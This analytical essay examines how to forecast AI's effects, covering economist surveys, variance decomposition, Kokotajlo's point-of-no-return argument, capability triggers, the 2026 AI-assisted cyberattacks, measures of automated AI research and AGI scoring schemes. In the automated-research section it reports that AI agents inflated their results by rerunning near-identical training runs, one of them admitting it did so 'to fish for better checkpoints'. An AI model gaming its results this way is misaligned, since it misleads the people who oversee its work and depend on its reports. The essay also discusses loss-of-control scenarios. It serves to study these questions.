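Even in the rapid scenario, where AI can outperform most people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects economic growth below the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The median forecast for labor force participation is a fall from about 62% to a level last seen before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute to AI about 10 million of the workers missing from the labor force, but they caution that the two scenarios may differ in other ways. Economists also expect rapid progress to raise the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households from 71% in 2023 to 80% by 2050. Their median unemployment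 forecast for the rapid scenario is only 6%, but that figure leaves out people who stop looking for work.

Their reasons were mostly about diffusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study with the same title, reports that economists cited the decades that passed between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the resulting productivity gains. Others pointed to aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

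The economists' forecasts for one of the study's deployment targets imply a long lag between capability and use. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects AI to assist 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. About three-quarters of work hours in 2030 would then not involve AI, even though AI could do most of that work as cheaply and reliably as people. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which counts only human hours and so leaves out jobs that AI has taken over completely.

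The economists' forecasts are less reliable than they look in a table. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to the underrepresented groups lowered the growth forecast for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5% and the participation forecast for 2050 from 58% to 55%. These changes are small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty but large compared with the differences between groups.

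The scenario probabilities are also going out of date. By mid-2026, the best systems already had a 50% time horizon of about two working days, so the slow scenario's programming condition looks easy to meet by 2030, even if freelance jobs are harder than METR's test tasks.

Changing the probabilities of the scenarios barely changes the economic forecast. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighted by the economists' average probabilities for the scenarios, these come to about 2.6%. Bayesian Investor, a blogger, gave the scenarios probabilities of 3%, 48% and 49%. Applying those probabilities to the economists' median forecasts gives 3.1%. The blogger's own growth forecast for 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year.

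### Dividing up the variance

Karger and colleagues measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from beliefs about capabilities and how much from beliefs about their effects. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Imagine picking a forecaster *I* at random, then picking a scenario *R* (rapid or not rapid) with the probabilities that this forecaster gives, and finally drawing an outcome *Y*, such as growth, from the forecaster's range for that scenario. The total variance of *Y* is

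V[*Y*] = E[V[*Y* | *R*, *I*]] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[V[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*]] + V[E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*]],

where E is an average and V a variance. In order, the four terms measure:

- how unsure forecasters are about the outcome when they know the scenario
- how much forecasters disagree about the outcome in the same scenario
- how unsure forecasters are about which scenario will happen
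- how much forecasters disagree about the probability of each scenario

The study illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters, here called Ann and Ben. Ann gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Ben gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Each forecaster's growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

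The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Ann's growth forecast for that scenario gets four times the weight of Ben's, because she thinks it four times as likely, so their combined forecast is 7.6%. Their combined forecast for the other case is 2.24%, which makes the gap between scenarios 5.36 points. The terms are then:

- uncertainty within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47
- disagreement within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19, where 0.64 and 0.04 are the weighted variances of their two growth forecasts
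- uncertainty about the scenario: 5.36² × 0.165 = 4.74, where 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9
- disagreement about the scenario: 5.36² × 0.15² = 0.65, since each gives a probability 15 points from the average

The last two terms make up 89% of the total of 6.05. If Ann and Ben knew which scenario would happen, they would have little uncertainty left and even less disagreement. Real economists were very different from Ann and Ben.

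| Source of variance | Ann and Ben | Economists: growth, 2025–2029 | Economists: growth, 2045–2049 | Economists: participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

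Learning whether AI progress by 2030 would be rapid reduces the variance in economists' growth forecasts by only about 5% on average. Most of the remaining variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2045–2049 were 1% and 7%. That range is four times as wide as the difference between the median forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

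Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. Disagreement about economic outcomes within a given scenario was about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario would occur.

### Cunningham's objection, and the problem of dates

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

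Published forecasts give him some support. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth as high as 18% a year. According to Cunningham's summaries, Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while in Korinek and Donghyun Suh's scenario AI automates all tasks within 20 years.

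But capabilities don't explain the whole gap. If Acemoglu's 0.71% productivity gain grew in proportion to the share of tasks AI affects, AI that affected every task would raise productivity by about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year. He wouldn't make this forecast, because his method is meant for small changes. But the calculation shows that the two forecasts also differ on how much AI saves on each task and how fast machines that replace scarce workers could multiply.

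The study may also overstate disagreement about effects. It treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so any disagreement over which is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. A rough estimate suggests that this matters little. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points if the answers followed a bell curve. Median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 differ by 0.6 points between the two scenarios. Together these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 points in growth, which accounts for less than 2% of the total variance. Counting that share as disagreement about capabilities instead would still leave disagreement about effects seven times as large.

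A more serious problem is that the dates don't match. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth question covers a period that ends at the start of 2030. A forecaster who expects the most powerful systems to arrive during 2030 should expect them to have no effect on growth in that period, however quickly AI spreads.

The later questions have the reverse problem, because the scenarios don't specify how capable AI will be after 2030. Suppose two economists agree that growth in the late 2040s will be 6% if AI keeps improving after 2030 and 3% if it stalls. If, in the rapid scenario, one thinks continued improvement is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, they will forecast growth of 5.4% and 3.6%. The study would count the whole difference as disagreement about effects, although they disagree only about capabilities.

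One respondent, Bayesian Investor, expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, so the choice of scenario made little difference to their 2050 forecast. Bayesian Investor suggests that other participants may have assumed progress would stop around 2030. The respondent also argues that capabilities and diffusion are hard to separate more than ten years ahead, because the speed of diffusion will depend on what AI can do.

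Some of the results fit this explanation. Among economists, disagreement within a scenario accounts for 12% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 and 40% for 2050. Among AI experts, it accounts for 14% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 and 31% for 2050. Economists' growth forecasts fit less well, because the share rises only from 16% to 19%. Views about effects could also diverge over 20 years even if forecasters agreed about later capabilities.

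A better clue comes from splitting the economists by whether they thought rapid progress more likely than the median economist did. If optimism about capabilities after 2030 affected the answers, the more optimistic group should expect larger effects in the later period, but not necessarily in the earlier one. In the rapid scenario, that group forecast growth of 3.3% for 2025–2029 and 4.0% for 2045–2049, while the other economists forecast 3.5% and 3.3%. These forecasts fit the expected pattern, but the two groups' answers overlap heavily, and the pattern does not appear among AI experts or superforecasters.

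Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could imagine different AI systems under the same label, which would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the effect was small because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable answer for capabilities in 2030, but it does not address what respondents assumed about the following two decades.

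Cunningham could also be right about people the study didn't reach. The researchers' list of industry professionals had about 2,200 names before they removed duplicates, and 30 people on it took part. Bayesian Investor suspects that the employees who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to spend a day on a survey. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. The cap is sensible for describing typical opinion, but it reduces the disagreement Cunningham was trying to explain.

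The study is therefore good evidence that economists who agree about AI in 2030 can still expect very different economies, but weaker evidence about why. A new survey could ask for growth in 2045–2049 given AI's capabilities in both 2030 and 2045. If the forecasts moved much closer together once respondents knew the 2045 capabilities, Cunningham's explanation would hold for the long run.

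## Matching the target to the decision

A government planning its pensions has to consider economic growth in the 2040s, however hard it is to predict. But a growth forecast may be of little use to people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay. At the time, many researchers defined transformative AI by its effect on the growth of world output.

### Kokotajlo's argument against growth

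The argument has four steps:

1. People forecast AI in order to decide what to do.
2. For people who want to reduce the risk from AI, what matters is the "point of no return," after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce it.
3. That point may come before economic growth accelerates.
4. Growth is therefore the wrong target for them.

Most people would agree that forecasts should guide action, but they face different decisions. A finance ministry estimating tax revenue needs a growth forecast even if Kokotajlo is right about everything else.

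Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return may come early. Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to arrive together. In one of his scenarios, an AI system costs $1 million a day to run, which is too expensive for ordinary office work but affordable for a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. In others, rival powers keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion damages public debate so badly that societies can no longer manage the risk.

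He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. In what is now the United Kingdom, the population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought, but he still held that much of the conquest was over before an observer would have noticed the change in growth.

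Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects economic growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano thinks companies will develop AI products so quickly that each generation of AI can speed up the economy before a much better one exists.

Even if Christiano is right about the order, growth may give too little warning. Suppose a government needs three years to prepare. It sees a 40% chance that the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, a 35% chance that it comes within three years afterwards, and a 25% chance that it comes later. If the government waits for growth to accelerate before preparing, it has only a 25% chance of being ready in time. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires a weaker claim than his third step, because growth is a poor warning sign unless it accelerates well before the point of no return.

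The best objection is that the point of no return has no observable date. If AI gradually takes over the work of institutions, nobody may be able to say when people lost control of them. One forecaster who had used growth in his own timelines agreed that risk mattered more, but called growth "the easy way out of this problem," though not an ideal one. Kokotajlo accepts that the point will probably be an extended period, but he would still rather work on a vague definition of it than adopt a precise definition of the wrong target.

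The point of no return fails Dafoe's criteria for a forecasting question, because no judge could resolve it and so nobody could learn from the score. Growth is still a poor target, since anyone can check it but the answer comes too late to be useful. Kokotajlo's reasoning about causes suggests a better option, forecasting the particular capabilities that would make a loss of control possible. On any account, these capabilities come before the loss of control, and testers can measure at least some of them.

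*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that growth could also stay low because governments block AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. A commenter there asks what metric would have shown computers replacing typists. The number of typists would have shown it, which is a reason to forecast narrow impacts instead of GDP when the decision concerns one group of workers.

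### Triggers and the cost of waiting

Sarma and colleagues argue in the RAND report that security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, while policies on jobs and education can follow observed effects such as layoffs. They consider a model that can help design dangerous pathogens a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need access to AI systems before release. They would keep supporting research and computing infrastructure whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting that support is expensive.

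A simple calculation shows why the same forecast can justify acting early on security but waiting on jobs. Suppose that a measure costs *C*, and that if the feared event happens, the measure prevents losses of *E* when taken early or *L* when taken only after the event begins. Someone who waits pays *C* only if the event happens. Acting early is better when the probability of the event is above

*C*/(*E* − *L* + *C*).

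The figures in the table are invented, in millions of dollars.

| | Security upgrade | Retraining program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 10 |
| Losses prevented by acting early | 10 | 15 |
| Losses prevented by waiting for the event | 4 | 12 |
| Probability above which acting early is better | 14% | 77% |

The security upgrade is cheap and loses most of its value if it comes late, so a modest probability is enough to justify it. The retraining program is expensive and works almost as well after layoffs begin, but only if the government can start it quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance and retraining capacity take years of legislation and administration to build. If that delay cut the losses prevented from 12 to 3, the threshold would fall from 77% to 45%.

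The harm from acting too early is easy to overlook, partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance rules that favor large companies over startups, barriers to open-source development, and limits that weaken the use of AI for defense. The harm from acting too late is more vivid, and people can cite a possible catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. If they write down *C*, *E* and *L*, they at least have to state how much the precaution costs and how much of the harm it would prevent.

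AI companies already use capability triggers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's July models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, which triggers stronger safeguards, but places them below that level in AI self-improvement. A forecast of when a model will reach one of these levels helps anyone who has to prepare the safeguards.

Governments have found this harder. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated tests that researchers designed to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, and propose triggers for reassessing plans instead. One such trigger is an AI system that can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" on its own.

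That trigger leaves open whose tasks to count and what success rate to require. METR's latest 50% time horizon is about one work week, and if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two work weeks around March 2027. The rough estimate from OpenAI's internal research tasks was only 2.2 hours in October 2026. If that keeps doubling about every five months, it will reach two work weeks around the end of 2028. Two officials who adopted the same trigger without agreeing on the tasks could therefore reassess their plans almost two years apart. They would also have to agree on a success rate, since requiring 80% would add more delay.

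### The cyberattacks of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability and limited access to its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review published in June, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

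The attacks came later. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate in October was roughly eight times the spring rate.

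Consider someone responsible for the security of a hospital's computers. Different targets would have given them different information at different times.

| Target | What the hospital could have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best AI system | At least one system had become much better at exploiting flaws | April |
| Capability of cheap open models | Ordinary attackers could get useful help from AI | Possibly before September, if someone was testing for it |
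| Deployment by attackers | Attackers were using open models and resold access | Late November |
| Impact, measured by breaches | Breaches had risen sharply, for reasons that needed investigation | October for the regulator, November for most people |

The capability news came about five months before attacks rose and seven months before the UK warning. Five months is enough time to install overdue updates and check backups. A hospital that waited for breach statistics would have had to do this during the attacks. The case supports the RAND rule on security.

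This example also shows how a capability target can mislead. The news in April was about a restricted model, but attackers made their gains partly with cheap models they could already use. The UK agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. A hospital that spent its whole budget on defending against exotic new flaws would have prepared for the wrong attacks. A forecast about cheap open models would have been more relevant to the hospital than one about the world's best model. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that a new capability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders only if attackers can overcome the practical obstacles to using it.

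The impact figures have the opposite weakness. They measure the harm defenders care about, but an increase in reported breaches doesn't show how many involved AI. Investigators believe many of the Japanese cases did. Whether AI was involved matters to a researcher studying AI, but much less to a hospital, which needs the same updates either way.

One case can't show how often capability news is a false alarm. We also don't know how many attacks the restriction on Mythos prevented. If it prevented many, the later figures understate the value of the capability warning, because prevented attacks don't appear in them.

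### Automated AI research as a target

Forecasters who think growth comes too late and single capabilities are too narrow often choose an intermediate target, the automation of AI research. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, progress in every other capability might accelerate. Sarma and colleagues call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's CSET, calls it a potential source of "major strategic surprise." The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely that was. Some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

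Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic measured the share of research using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads," it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

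By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

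A month later, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a much harder test, in which researchers asked AI agents to invent a new way of training a model. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains AI models, and no internet access.

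GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. The figure is 35% under a more generous comparison, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of several runs makes the method look better than it is. With ten runs that differ only by chance, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. A person therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time such an agent saves.

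Newer models fell short of the paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of the human method. This suggests the agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

Another test had a similar outcome. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. They knew that AI had written the attempts, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' logs show, independently of those verdicts, that the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

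These tests are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because AI could lead a quarter of a company's tasks without being able to complete one original project from start to finish. A researcher who chooses a problem and then asks Claude to build a tool, run an experiment and plot the results can count the task as one that AI led. Epoch AI's agents also had to choose the approach and judge whether it had worked.

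### Share of work and speed of progress

Neither result measures how much faster AI is making AI research. Suppose that the 26% represents the time people would once have needed for those tasks. If AI leads a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* at 26% and *k* at 5, research is 1.26 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%.

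That is too pessimistic for Anthropic, where AI also helps with most of the other work. Suppose AI triples the speed of the 26%, speeds up another 64% by half, and does nothing for the last 10%. Research would then be about 1.6 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but the result fits what Anthropic said in the same month. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

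The share of tasks that AI leads can rise even when work gets no faster. A team that used to do 100 tasks a month might now also give AI 35 minor tasks that nobody would have done before. AI would then lead 35 of the 135 tasks, or 26%, even if the original 100 took as long as before.

More output has the same problem. An analysis by Kwa examines how much Anthropic's increased code output has sped up its researchers, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. In the discussion of the analysis, one commenter says they can test product ideas more quickly but find good ones about as often as before.

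A third quantity is how fast models improve. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but we can't tell from this how much of the acceleration AI caused, because more computing power and more staff also speed up progress. AI could also be contributing a lot while progress stays steady. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace, for instance if the remaining problems are harder.

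A forecasting question therefore has to specify which quantity to forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider if AI "substantially" automates more than 50% of AI research. In August, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if AL4 counts as substantial, and well past it if AL3 does.

How much AI speeds up research matters most for planning, but it is also the hardest quantity to observe, because nobody can see how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. Asking them is not enough. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.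 Someone who forecasts only full automation could therefore miss an earlier acceleration that matters for planning.

Outside inspectors can see more evidence than a survey collects, but they can't always publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Inspectors might have to judge the outcome of a forecasting question that depends on such data, and the public would have to trust their verdict.

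The Forecasting Research Institute ran a LEAP survey on AI research in late 2025, and most of its questions used proxies that outsiders can check. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

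The set had only 15 problems, so solving a few more was enough to look like five years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter pointed out that the four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The forecasts were clearly too low, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence about how fast AI research will go.

Other survey questions covered what AI research needs or what it might lead to. The median expert expected the total capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million over about five years. More computing power might speed up research without any automation, and investors might raise a company's value because they expect automation that never comes. In an earlier pilot,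 METR and the institute asked about acceleration more directly. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the acceleration of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical scenarios (METR, 2025).

### Which transformation comes first

Even a good measure of AI research would not suit every plan. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could transform the world in several ways, and that the best preparations depend on which comes first. It describes three possible paths, and the table adds targets that would suit each.

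| Path | What Forethought would prepare | Useful targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads to very rapid progress | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown | Speed of AI research inside companies |
| AI transforms the economy before it reaches AGI | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and checks on concentrated power | Growth, employment and the use of AI agents |
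| AI first changes how people find information and make decisions | Ways to measure which AI tools are trustworthy | Reliance on AI for information, and the accuracy of its answers |

On the first path, Kokotajlo is right to criticize growth as a measure, because the economy would give no warning. On the second, growth and employment would show the change before the greatest dangers arrived, much as Christiano expects. On the third, the early effects would be on what people believe, so neither growth nor the speed of AI research would reveal much.

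Forethought thinks AI that falls short of AGI will probably be capable enough to change a great deal, because technologies rarely improve in large jumps. It also thinks people today have a particular advantage in working on early changes, since those who come later can work on the later ones, probably with much more help from AI. It still takes seriously the argument that AGI matters most in the end and that forecasters should therefore concentrate on the fastest path to it, partly because few other people would be working on the problem if progress were that sudden.

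Forethought considers the order of these changes at least as useful to know as their dates. Forecasters can ask about the order directly, for example whether annual US growth will exceed 5% before a leading AI company reports that AI leads 90% of its research. This question can resolve even if forecasters are wrong by a decade about when either event will happen, but it would still need a deadline and a rule for companies that stop reporting.

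The order may also depend on what people do. Forethought considers a path of sudden progress unusually dangerous, and it suggests speeding up technologies, such as coordination tools, that would help societies handle later changes. Forecasters who predict which change will come first should therefore state whether they assume anyone will try to alter the order.

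## Breaking a technology into abilities and tasks

A target can suit a decision and still be too broad to forecast well. "AGI", for example, covers more skills than anyone can picture at once. Decomposition splits a hard forecast into parts that are easier to estimate, then combines the estimates. The most direct way is to split the technology itself, either into the mental abilities a general AI system would need or into the tasks it would do at work. These parts are easier to measure, but forecasters need a rule for recombining them, and two reasonable rules can produce very different forecasts from the same measurements.

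### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It breaks that thinking into abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of mental test results. A common version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and draw ten domains from the rest.

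Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100. The table shows what share of those points GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
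| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Average ("AGI Score") | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on storing memories, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, such as by applying a correction a user made last week. Both also lost points on retrieval because they often made up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Some of the details look arbitrary, such as giving one point each to planning and to using a mouse quickly and accurately. Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 were for vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Without those two domains, GPT-4 would score 34% and GPT-5 59%, a gain of 25 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the theory is well tested, but that the weights, the adaptation of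 human tests to machines and the rule for combining the results are all matters of judgment.

The scores are also getting old, as the Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. People have to grade the tasks themselves, and different graders may reach different totals, so a forecasting question about the AGI Score needs a named grader who has agreed to do the work. More recent claims about AGI have had even less support. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, without giving a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, the model Huang meant, with the tests that researchers have proposed, and notes that nobody has directly evaluated it on some of the relevant abilities.

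### The average and the weakest ability

An average allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on storing memories, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit its usefulness. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with a family of rules. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the combined score is

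((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores lower the result more. It becomes the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest of the ten scores as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

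These figures depend heavily on what replaces a zero score. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 gets one-millionth of full marks for storing memories, the geometric mean of the profile above is about 15%. If it gets 1%, the mean is 39%, though no test could distinguish between those two levels of memory. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, but almost any difficult test would have produced a low score.

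The choice of rule changes the forecast. The average rose by about one point a month between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through the two averages reaches 95% around September 2028. The lowest score was zero for both models, so a straight line through those scores stays at zero.

Neither line is very reliable. Part of the rise in the average came from adding sight and hearing, and the remaining points may be harder to gain. The lowest score, by contrast, stays at zero for years while other abilities improve, and could then jump. If someone solved memory storage tomorrow, GPT-5's lowest score would be 30%, its score for speed.

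A better method is to forecast each gap separately. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, ask whether each one needs ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as fundamental as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. At that pace, AI would reach the human average of 88.9% in another ten months. On a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models still scored barely above chance, so extrapolating from scores gives no date.

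Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he says that newer models have made him more confident in this forecast (Khoja and Hiscott).

The 95% threshold is a clever choice because a system must earn more than half the points in every domain to pass it. A system that loses five or more points in any one domain fails. By contrast, a system could reach 90% with no memory storage at all.

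Splitting the forecast also shows where people disagree. Suppose there is an 85% chance that engineers close all the other gaps by the end of 2028, and that this is independent of progress on memory. Khoja's 50% forecast then implies a 59% chance of solving memory storage in time. Someone who accepts the 85% but puts the chance of solving memory storage at only 40% should forecast 34%. The two of them could then limit their debate to memory research.

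Forecasters asked when AI will solve long-term memory would first have to agree on what counts as solving it. Developers can partly make up for poor memory by giving a model a very long text to work from or a tool for searching its records. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on work that lasts for days or weeks. But the software around a model can greatly change its results. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, when it ran in the organizers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The difference shows that a question about an ability should specify whether the model has to work without such help, even though preserving reasoning between requests isn't long-term memory.

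### A different list of ten

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system, including its tools. Their team at Google DeepMind, which included Allan Dafoe, also divides intelligence into ten parts, but chooses different ones. Attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows) each have a category, but mathematics doesn't, and the team treats speed as a separate property. A system with excellent mathematics and poor social skills would therefore look better on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues.

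The DeepMind team would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system would get a percentile for each of the ten faculties, but no overall score. The team thinks a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work.

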